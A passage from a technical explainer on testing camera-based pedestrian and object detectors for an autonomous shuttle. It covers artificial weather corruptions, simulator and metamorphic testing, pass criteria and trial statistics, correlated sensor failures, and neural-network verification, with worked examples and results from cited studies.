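| Road recordings | High, because of the waiting and labelling | Almost none | Highest, but only for the places and days recorded |

Because filters take little compute, a program can search for failures. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust* (Pavlitskaya, 2022) describes such a search with YOLOv3, a widely used detector, in crowded scenes. The program alters images and reports a bug only if the detector performs significantly worse on the altered image than on the clean one. This can reveal weaknesses that nobody put on the list. But the number of bugs depends on where and how long the program searches, so the shuttle's operator can't use it to estimate how often the detector will fail.

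Testers should use generated images with more caution. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, left them out of their tests. They found that repainting images in another style exaggerated textures and colours, and that translating images from one setting to another worked only if the input resembled the translator's training images.

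At the opposite extreme, *RB-Dust* (2023) describes a staged test with real dust. A person stood beside a farm track, 10, 20 or 30 metres from the camera, while a tractor drove past and covered them wholly or partly in dust. The distances were known, but the amount of dust depended on the tractor and the air. The test produced 45 images of people, all with the same background. A filter could make as many images in seconds, but the dust would be simulated.

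A simulator lets the vehicle react to what it detects, so a tester can see whether it stops. Some evidence suggests that simulated failures match real ones. LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, compared simulated and field tests of a weeding robot. The simulation revealed the problems that had caused 87% of the failures in the field, and one problem that the field tests had not revealed. But these were navigation problems, so the 87% doesn't show how well a simulator imitates a camera in fog.

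### Do errors in single images become driving failures?

A car will probably still drive safely if its segmentation model mistakes some sky for a building. A small error in lane position can be much worse, because the car steers slightly wrong, the next image shows the road from a worse angle, and the error grows. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore tested image changes both on single images and in simulated driving.

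Researchers searched 2,943 papers, ranked them, and read down the list until ten papers in a row added nothing new. This gave them 38 kinds of image change. They dropped those that made the correct answer unclear, such as turning the road upside down, and one kind of blur that took too long to compute during a drive, then tested the remaining 32. To set the severity, they strengthened each change until they could no longer understand the scene themselves, went back one step, and divided the range up to that point into five levels.

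The single-image tests used SegFormer, a segmentation model, on computer-generated street scenes. The driving tests used DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. It was trained separately for two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, where it had to complete ten roads at each of the five levels. A run failed if the car left its lane or had not finished after 200 seconds. With unaltered images, DAVE-2 completed every road in both simulators.

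The table shows some of the results, averaged over the five levels. The SegFormer column gives the average overlap between predicted and true areas, which was 0.66 on unchanged images.

| Change | SegFormer overlap | Udacity runs completed | Donkey Car runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered black and white pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
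| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

The image changes that most reduced accuracy on single images often had little effect on driving. Scattered pixels cut SegFormer's overlap by more than a third but caused only two failures in 100 drives. Snow hardly affected SegFormer, but in snow the Udacity car left the road in 35 of its 50 runs. A team that used the SegFormer results to choose conditions for driving tests might have skipped snow.

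However, the experiment can't show whether a particular image error led to a particular crash, because SegFormer did not drive the car. The two networks also have different designs and training images. To trace errors to failures, the researchers would need to record a perception model's mistakes while another part of the same system uses its output to drive.

The two simulators also gave different results. The same fog caused 23 failures in one and five in the other, so a pass in a single simulator is weak evidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the results differ partly because Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car uses a simpler model of motion.

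Counting only failures also misses some of the harm. The Udacity car completed all 50 runs with zigzag lines drawn over the image, but its side-to-side movement was about six times normal.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained both networks further on altered images and tested them in simulated weather. In fog, SegFormer's overlap rose from 0.365 to 0.520, and the share of test roads DAVE-2 completed rose from 14% to 57%. This suggests that simple filters can prepare a model for more elaborate weather effects. But the altered images included a fog filter and a snow filter, so fog and snow were not entirely new to the models. The extra training also used new scenes and roads, and DAVE-2 improved from 64% to 78% even in clear weather. The study had no comparison model trained on the same roads with unaltered images, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the filters.

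In the largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The paper lists only seven failures for the original model under that condition, and the other results imply 14 runs per condition.

### Testing without new labels

Labelling is a large part of the work of a test, because someone has to draw a box around every pedestrian. Metamorphic testing avoids the labelling by comparing two outputs of the same model. The tester changes the input in a known way and states how the two outputs should be related. If the tester only adds fog, the detector should still find each pedestrian it found in the clear picture, in about the same place. If the tester shifts the whole picture to the left, the boxes should shift with it.

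Suppose the shuttle has recorded 10,000 unlabelled frames, and its detector marks 4,000 pedestrians in them. After the tester adds fog with a visibility of 150 metres, the detector marks only 3,000 of those pedestrians. This shows that the detector has lost a quarter of its detections, and the tester didn't have to label any frames to find out.

This test measures prediction stability, so it does not count a pedestrian whom the detector misses in both the clear and the foggy picture as a failure. With a small labelled set, testers can measure recall in clear air and use it to estimate recall in fog. If the detector finds 90% of pedestrians in clear air and misses a quarter of those in fog, its recall in fog is about 68%, as long as it doesn't find people in fog whom it missed in clear air.

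Testers must also define how the system should respond to each altered image. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) notes that earlier research had not worked out testing principles specific to detectors, whose output is more complicated than a single label. A detector may lose one box, add another and move a third, and the tester has to decide which of these changes count as failures. A driving system should steer about the same in fog as in clear weather but drive more slowly, so a test that required the same speed would penalise correct behaviour.

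The detector also shouldn't have to find someone who has become invisible. With a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian 100 metres away keeps only 0.25% of their contrast. The 80 brightness steps between the coat and the wall shrink to 0.2, which an ordinary image file can't record. The rule should therefore apply only at distances where people can still see the pedestrian in the foggy picture. Lambertenghi and colleagues set their limit by whether a person can still understand the scene. That would be too loose here, because a viewer can recognise a street without seeing everyone in it.

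### Do results on artificial images predict results on real ones?

The main objection to filters and simulators is that a model that does well on the images they produce may not do well on real ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues made the best-known case for this objection in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, including 38 corruptions. Seven were natural, meaning that nobody had altered the images. These included a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, objects in a variety of scenes, video frames, and photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified.

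Models that do better on the standard test usually do better on other images too. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images. β is the accuracy on the shifted images expected of ordinary models with the same acc₁. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 68% on new photographs, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

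By this measure, most training methods meant to improve robustness did not help with the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but even that gained the best models only about 1 to 2 points on newly collected photographs, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing. Robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

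Training can give a network a high effective robustness (ρ) and still make it less accurate on difficult images. Networks trained to resist attacks had an average ρ of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but for ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average. The networks had become so much worse on the standard test that their poor results on the video frames were better than expected.

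Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, replied with four new test sets of real images. One, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. Training it with two methods that artificially distort the training images reduced this to 53.2%, while its error rate on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed (from 7.9% to 8.0%). The artificial distortions therefore helped with real images, and better accuracy on ordinary photographs can't explain the gain.

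Another of their test sets, which is closer to our problem, consists of 1,000 real blurry photographs found by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which gives a later account of the same experiment, reports that every method that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on these photographs. This supports using artificial blur to choose between training methods. But the real photographs have no sharp copies to compare them with, so the experiment doesn't show that a model loses as much accuracy under artificial blur as under real blur.

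Artificial changes to images did not always help. When Hendrycks and colleagues took classifiers trained on North American shop fronts and tested them on French ones, error rates roughly doubled, and none of the training methods they tried helped much. They concluded that no method consistently improves robustness.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. None of Taori and colleagues' natural shifts was designed around bad weather or a poor camera, so it is not surprising that training on noise doesn't help a model recognize a French bakery or a chair photographed from an odd angle. Artificial changes seem useful when they resemble the real change, as artificial blur resembles real blur. For the shuttle, a good average over many corruptions is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform in fog, but a good result in realistic artificial fog may be some evidence.

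There is much less evidence for weather than for blur. The weather in Lambertenghi and colleagues' driving tests was simulated, and they warn that the gains may not carry over to real roads. *RB-Dust* provides real images, but only 45 show a person, and its authors knew of no other open dataset showing people covered by dust. A project therefore can't look up how well results with its fog filter predict results in real fog.

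The shuttle's engineers can test whether artificial fog affects detection with their own camera as real fog does. On a foggy morning, they could put a dummy on the route at 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres, measure the visibility and photograph the dummy at each distance. On a clear day, they would photograph the same scenes again, use a filter to add fog with the same visibility, and compare the detector's results at each distance. If the detector found the dummy in 90% of the artificial pictures and 60% of the real ones, the filter would be missing something, perhaps camera noise or droplets on the lens. If the results agreed, the engineers would have a reason to trust the filter in other scenes along the route. They would need to repeat the comparison on many mornings, and separately at night, when the headlamps light the fog in front of the camera.

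## What result should count as a pass?

Suppose the shuttle's operator accepts any detector with an average recall of at least 80% across noise, blur, rain, glare and fog. A detector that finds 95% of pedestrians in the first four conditions and 25% in fog would pass with an average of 81%, while one that finds 79% in every condition would fail.

Like the mCE, such an average gives rare and common conditions the same weight, and weighting by frequency would hide poor results in fog even more. Recall also counts every missed object equally, whether it is a parked car 200 metres away or a child ten metres ahead.

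### Floors, drops and curves

A floor sets a minimum result for each condition and severity. For example, the shuttle's detector might have to find 95% of pedestrians within 40 metres when visibility is 100 metres, and even a perfect result in rain would not make up for missing that target. The drawback is that every condition needs enough test images of its own.

The operator could instead limit the drop from nominal performance, say to five percentage points. This criterion is weak on its own, because a detector that finds 60% of pedestrians in clear air and 57% in fog would pass, while one that finds 99% in clear air and 93% in fog would fail.

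A curve of performance against severity shows where a detector falls below the floor and how steeply its performance is dropping there. If recall drops from 96% to 70% as visibility goes from 100 to 90 metres, a pass at 100 metres leaves almost no margin, because fog on a real road varies from one bend to the next. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) plots such curves for three versions of the YOLO detector and for RT-DETR, another detector. Under a mix of corruptions, the average precision of all four fell steadily as severity rose, so testers can probably estimate the curve from a few severities. But an average over thousands of images can fall smoothly even if the detector misses a particular pedestrian at one severity and finds them again at a higher one.

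### Counting errors by the harm they do

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for a system that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians. It rates missing a pedestrian as a very high severity hazard. It rates unnecessary braking as high severity, because this can also kill and the driver cannot counteract it. Both hazards lead to requirements on the detector.

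A tester could turn such ratings into weights and add up the weighted errors, but many small improvements could then offset a failure to detect a child. Setting a separate limit for each hazard prevents this.

For a vehicle, the harm from a late detection depends mainly on whether it can still stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, build their pass criterion on this formula:

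stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here, s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). In the simulated tests, a car approaches a stop sign at that speed while five detectors look for the sign. The detectors pass if their average confidence reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign and does not fall below 0.75 afterwards.

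The second condition matters because a car might start to brake and then release the brake when the sign seems to vanish. On a rainy night, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, dropped to 0.55 three metres later and did not reach 0.75 until about 12.5 metres. This run would have passed a test that only required the detectors to find the sign at least once.

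Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road distance in all their experiments, including those in heavy rain. By their formula, a car on a wet road would need about twice that distance, so their criterion is too lenient in the conditions where detection is worst.

In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) rate a detector by the farthest distance at which it reliably finds an object. They drove a car towards a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian on a test track with artificial rain. For each distance, they estimated the probability that the detector's score (its confidence multiplied by the overlap of its box with the true one) exceeded a threshold. The metric is the farthest distance at which that probability is high enough, averaged over a range of thresholds.

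On a rainy night, the detector DyHead had a slightly higher average precision for the sedan than GLIP (0.144 against 0.133). But GLIP's reliable range was 37 metres and DyHead's was 22, so choosing by average precision would have meant a reliable range 15 metres shorter. The two measures agreed in 11 of the 16 comparisons. The ranges are not safe distances, because the average includes lenient thresholds. The dummy also wore a plastic rain poncho, which made it easier to see.

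### If a person can see it

As with metamorphic tests, a floor can apply only while the pedestrian is still visible. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base this limit on human sight in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's.

They measure the change with visual information fidelity (VIF), a score that estimates how much of the original picture's information survives:

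visual change = 1 − VIF

A value of 0 means that the change is invisible to people or improves the picture, and 1 means that nothing useful is left. This measure was chosen over the settings of the program that makes the change, because the same setting can have opposite effects. For example, brightening may reveal a car in a dark photograph but hide one in a pale photograph.

The researchers used the CV-HAZOP checklist to pick eight corruptions that could plausibly cause an accident. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one showed a car. The pictures included 1,000 altered versions for each corruption, plus their originals. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers sorted the answers by how much the picture had visibly changed and used a statistical test to find the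 point where people began to do significantly worse.

They did this twice, once for how often people were right and once for how often people gave the same answer as on the original image. The table shows some of the limits for ImageNet photographs.

| Corruption | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
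| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Changed contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Each limit gives a requirement that a program can check:

- Correctness: on images changed by no more than the limit, the model must be right at least as often as on the originals.
- Consistency: on images changed by no more than the limit, the model must keep its answer at least as often as it does on the 5% of images with the smallest changes. This check needs no labels.

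Hu and colleagues state that a limit holds only for images like those in the experiment. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, people tolerated less frost (0.61), and for changes in contrast, the limit for unchanged answers was the higher of the two limits.

### What the human standard exposed

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues checked met the requirements with 95% confidence. But no model lost more than about half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet photographs, where it had the easy task of telling cars from everything else.

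The check is also very strict. ResNet-50 was right on 99.5% of the original pictures and 99.1% of the noisy ones. The margin for statistical error was one point, so a model as accurate as ResNet-50 on the originals would need to classify more than 100% of the noisy pictures correctly to pass. A project that adopts these requirements should use a larger test or state in advance how large a drop it will accept.

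On CIFAR-10 the losses were large enough to matter. When the contrast changed within the range that people tolerate, a network trained with Gaussian noise fell from 99.3% to 92.6%, while an ordinary network fell only from 99.5% to 98.1%. This fits the earlier finding that training with noise can make a network worse at low contrast.

Hu and colleagues also report that their check found weaknesses that the usual benchmarks missed. Their best evidence is that ImageNet-C includes less frost, blur and noise than people can cope with. One of their main examples looks doubtful. Under JPEG compression, a network that ranked second of seven for accuracy came last for consistency. It was right on 99.4% of the originals and changed its answer on 6.35% of the compressed pictures. With only two possible answers, its accuracy on the compressed pictures could not have been above about 94.2%, yet the paper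 gives 96.6%. The figures for another network conflict in the opposite direction, so two entries in the results may have been swapped.

### Is human sight the right bar?

People have accidents in fog, so a detector that sees as well as they do may still not be safe enough. Human accuracy may also be lower than what the image allows. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 7,718 people, 14 corruptions and the whole range of visual change, up to pictures with nothing left to recognise. None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the whole range of Gaussian noise. But the best three were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85, so those images still contained information that people could not use in a fifth of a second.

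An attentive driver has more time than that, so a model that meets the limits may still miss a pedestrian the driver would have noticed.

Human sight may also be the wrong guide to which tests a model needs. Shen and colleagues found that four kinds of noise affected people in almost the same way. The networks performed better on heavy uniform noise than on heavy Gaussian noise, although people could hardly tell the two apart. A tester who used one kind of noise to stand for all four because they look alike could miss a failure.

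Hu and colleagues acknowledge the opposite worry, that human performance may seem too hard for models to match. That is a poor reason to lower the standard for a vehicle, and human performance works best as a minimum. If people can see the pedestrian in the camera image at 40 metres, the image contains enough information for a model to find them. The shuttle still has to stop in time when people can't see the pedestrian, so in that case the requirement must be based on its stopping distance.

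### The weather at which a detector first fails

Pettersen and Zhu look for the strength of bad weather at which a detector stops working. They record the detector's output on a clear photograph, then add artificial fog in steps of 2.5%, up to the program's maximum, until the detector names a different class or puts its box in a different place. The fog strength at that step is the first failure for that photograph. The detector's score is the average first failure over all photographs, so a higher score means that the detector tolerates more fog.

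They tested four detectors on 100 photographs, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, under fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening. Faster R-CNN averaged 71.9% over the seven conditions, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. YOLOv11s, the newer YOLO model, scored slightly higher than YOLOv5s in fog (61.1% against 59.0%) but lower in snow (15.1% against 19.3%).

Faster R-CNN first failed in fog at an average strength of 70%, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that relying on it in thicker fog can be dangerous. Thinner fog can be dangerous too, because the detector fails earlier than the average on many photographs. For Detectron2 in fog, the standard deviation was 25 points. If a detector's first failures followed a bell curve with an average of 70% and that spread, it would fail on one photograph in six by 45% strength and on one in twenty by 29%. An operator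 who accepted failure in one scene in twenty would then have to set the limit at 29%. Pettersen and Zhu suggest combining the average with the standard deviation.

The method has other gaps that a project would need to close:

- The score measures stability, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses in clear air never counts.
- Only the best-recognised object in each picture counts. This will often be a large, close one, so a small figure in the distance could disappear much earlier without affecting the score.
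- The percentages are settings of a program. Pettersen and Zhu write that fog must be tied to visibility, and rain to millimetres, before anyone can use the thresholds on a road.

Some of the weather effects also gave odd results. All the detectors lost confidence sharply at the first trace of snow and then gradually recovered as it got heavier, which suggests a fault in the snow program. This pattern also shows why it helps to test every severity level, since a quicker search that relied on failures only getting worse with severity could have missed an early one.

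In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu applied the method to detectors that find cones for a driverless racing car. Extra training on artificial bad weather raised the average score from 83.9% to 89.6%. In snow, however, the best retrained model scored 69.7%, below the original model's 72.4%. The retraining would have met a pass criterion based on the average, but might have failed one that set a minimum score for snow.

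### How many trials does a pass need?

Suppose a detector has a true failure rate p, and a tester runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

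p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, we can bound the failure rate at 3/n with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing this separately for eight conditions at five severities each, or 40 combinations, would take 1.2 million trials. Pooling the combinations into one test of 30,000 trials would bring back the original problem, because the densest fog would get only 750 trials, and 750 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 250.

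A weaker requirement needs far fewer trials. Showing that a detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians takes 59 trials without a miss, or about 2,400 for all 40 combinations.

The figure of 1.2 million is also optimistic, because it assumes that the detector never fails during the trials. A detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. Its chance of getting through all 40 combinations without a failure is about 6 in a million. A sensible plan therefore allows a few failures and uses more trials. Allowing one failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so each combination needs 47,000 trials, and allowing two raises it to 6.3/n, or 63,000 trials. The tester must fix the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand, because anyone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will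 eventually pass some detectors that should have failed.

### Frames and copies are not separate trials

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but successive frames are so alike that they do not count as 30,000 independent trials.

Statisticians correct for correlation between frames by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames in each encounter and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 pedestrian encounters of 300 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 frames count as about 200 independent ones. A run with no failures would then bound the failure rate at about 1.5%, which is 150 times weaker than a bound of 1 in 10,000. But with no failures, the correlation can't be estimated, so it is safer to count each encounter as a single trial, which gives a bound of 3%.

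Several corruptions of one photograph have the same weakness. Adding fog at 41 strengths shows how much fog it takes to hide one pedestrian from the detector, but not how well the detector would find a pedestrian with different clothes on another street. Pettersen and Zhu generated 57,400 altered images from 200 original photographs, using seven conditions at 41 strengths each. Even if none of the images had caused a failure, the failure rate in new scenes could be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5%, and that limit would hold only if the photographs were a fair sample of those scenes.

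### From missed images to missed pedestrians

A vehicle can miss an object in some frames and still stop for it, so the acceptable failure rate per image may be much higher than the acceptable failure rate for the vehicle. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works out how the two rates relate for a camera on a taxiing aircraft that warns the crew of no-entry signs. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking out, so the safety assessment allows it once in 1,000 flight hours. The assessment assigns part of that allowance to missed signs, 4 in 10,000 flights, and halves it to 2 in 10,000 signs because an aircraft meets an average of two signs per flight.

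The software looks at 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of them. The table shows the highest miss rate per image that would meet the target of 2 in 10,000 under three possible rules, calculated with the binomial formula as if misses in different images were independent. The last column gives the chance of a false alarm over 12 images if the network wrongly detects a sign in 1% of images and those errors are also independent.

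| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest allowed miss rate per image | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 12% | about 1 in a billion |

On this reasoning, a network that misses one image in eight or nine could be part of a system that misses one sign in 5,000. The rule also sets the trade-off between missed signs and false alarms, so the pass mark for the network depends on the software that comes after it.

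The calculation fails when the misses share a cause. As Pai points out, a trained network that no longer learns gives the same answer whenever it gets the same image. Its misses therefore tend to occur in successive images, as with the pedestrian in fog. Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000, condensation or a parked vehicle hides the sign in all 12 images. The system then misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the target, even if the network detects every other sign.

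Adding a second sensor raises the same problem. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 case out of 10,000. But suppose 5% of encounters happen in heavy rain, where each sensor misses 15% of pedestrians, and each misses about 0.26% otherwise. Each still misses 1% overall. But even if their misses are independent within each weather condition, both now miss the same pedestrian in about 1 case out of 900, and nearly all of those cases are in the rain.

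The tests by Vassilev and colleagues give an example of detectors with a shared cause of failure. In clear simulated weather, with an ambulance partly hiding the stop sign, the average confidence of all five detectors was effectively zero at the stopping distance. Using five detectors instead of one gave no benefit, perhaps partly because all five had trained on the same collection of images. Rain can be a shared cause of failure for the whole vehicle, since it puts drops on the camera's lens, interferes with laser scanners and roughly doubles the car's stopping distance.

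The shuttle's engineers can look for shared causes by recording which sensors missed the pedestrian in each encounter. If the camera and the radar each miss 10 of 100 pedestrians in fog, and their errors are independent, they should miss about one pedestrian in common. If they miss the same eight pedestrians, the engineers can't multiply the two rates and have to measure how often the complete system fails.

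## Can a mathematical proof replace test images?

A tester who adds fog to a photograph at 41 strengths can find failures at any of them but can't rule out a failure at a strength in between. A mathematical proof can rule it out, because it covers every change within a stated bound. But a proof usually applies to a single photograph, and it covers only the kind of change specified in it. Proofs can therefore replace many altered copies of a photograph, but testers still need the photographs themselves.

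### What a proof establishes

For a model f, an image x and a limit b, the usual statement to prove is:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ that alters no pixel value by more than b

Worst-case robustness for one image means that no permitted change to that image alters the system's output. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such statements. It may find a proof or a counterexample, which is a permitted change that alters the output. It may also run out of time before determining whether the statement is true.

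Sampling can find counterexamples but can't rule them out, because even if a thousand random changes leave the output the same, the next one may alter it. Engineers must also check that f(x) is correct, because a proof that the output stays the same, like prediction stability, doesn't involve the correct label.

### Interval bounds by hand

Take a model that looks at only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. It answers "pedestrian" if this score is positive:

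score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1

ReLU, a standard building block of vision networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For an image with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the answer is "pedestrian".

The simplest kind of proof tracks the range of values each quantity can take, one step at a time. The table shows this for two limits on the change.

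| Quantity | Each pixel changes by up to 0.1 | Each pixel changes by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Lower bound on the score | 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.3 |

For changes of up to 0.1, the score can't fall below 0.1. It stays positive, which proves that the answer is always "pedestrian". For changes of up to 0.2, the calculated lower bound is −0.3, which doesn't prove that the answer stays the same. The true minimum is 0.1, so the answer is still "pedestrian" for every permitted change, but the calculation is too crude to show it. It combines the lowest value of the first ReLU, which occurs only at x₁ = 0.6, with the highest value of the second, which occurs only at x₁ = 1.0, and no image can have both values of x₁.

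The answer can actually change once the limit exceeds 0.25. With a limit of 0.26, x₂ can rise to 0.56, and if x₁ stays at 0.8, the score is −0.02. Only about 2% of the permitted changes change the answer, so a tester who tried 100 permitted changes at random would have a 15% chance of finding no failure. In a real image with thousands of pixels, the share can be far smaller, because random noise rarely shifts the pixels in the direction of the nearest error.

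### Tighter bounds and case splitting

A verifier can get a better bound by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the pixels. For changes of up to 0.2, the input to the second ReLU, z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, lies between −0.3 and 0.5. In that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.625z + 0.1875, which joins its values at the two ends. Putting the line in place of the ReLU gives:

score ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − (0.625(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1875) + 0.1 = 0.375x₁ − 1.625x₂ + 0.5375

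Now x₁ appears only once, so it can't take two values at once. The lowest value of this expression is −0.05, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5. That is much closer to the true minimum than −0.3, but it still isn't a proof.

Splitting the problem into two cases finishes it:

- If x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, the second ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The score is then 1.1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1 because x₂ is at most 0.5.
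- If x₁ + x₂ is less than 1, the second ReLU is zero. The score is then x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, which is at least 0.2.

The score is positive in both cases, so the answer is "pedestrian" for every permitted change.

Real verifiers repeat this process, known as branch and bound. They compute bounds, split a ReLU if the bounds are too loose, and compute new bounds for each case. The number of cases can double with every split, so 30 undecided ReLUs could mean more than a billion cases. Good bounds settle most cases without further splits.

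A verifier can also split a pixel's range. In the example, dividing the range of x₁ into eight equal parts is enough for plain intervals to complete the proof. But this is infeasible for a large image, because halving the range of each of its 150,528 pixel values would give 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ cases.

### What verifiers could solve in 2026

Research groups compare their verifiers every year in VNN-COMP, a competition that runs them on standard problems with a time limit. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

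The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That percentage is a poor measure of performance on vision, because almost a third of the problems concern small networks that classify sentences. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the image problems.

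| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

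A network with fewer parameters can be harder to verify. The winner solved every problem for VGG-16 but fewer than two thirds of those for Vision Transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Vision Transformers contain operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound. The size of the change to the image also affects how hard a proof is. The VGG-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values, but Ladner and colleagues do not state how large the changes are.

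These shares don't describe ordinary images either, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Vision Transformer problems leave out images that a basic method could already prove. The Vision Transformer problems also leave out images for which a standard attack found a counterexample.

The traffic sign result is the most relevant to driving, and no tool proved any statement there. The networks are compact, with weights that are mostly +1 or −1, and are meant for devices with little computing power. Two of the three recognise more than 95% of German signs in the ordinary test. The permitted changes were 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The result shows that a network can have high accuracy in the ordinary test and very poor worst-case robustness, but three images per network are too few to show how often this happens.

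Another set of problems used a simplified version of the YOLO detector on 52 × 52 pixel images. The tools had to prove that at least one box would still identify the object with enough confidence. The winner proved this for 66 of the 72 problems, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes straight-line bounds but never splits cases, proved it for eight. Such a proof would not rule out extra boxes around things that aren't there.

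### The cost of a provable network

Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier to find, but such networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for several of them. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

| Test images | Permitted change per pixel value | Nominal accuracy | Certified accuracy |
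|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 brightness steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 brightness steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 brightness step | 41.2% | 27.8% |

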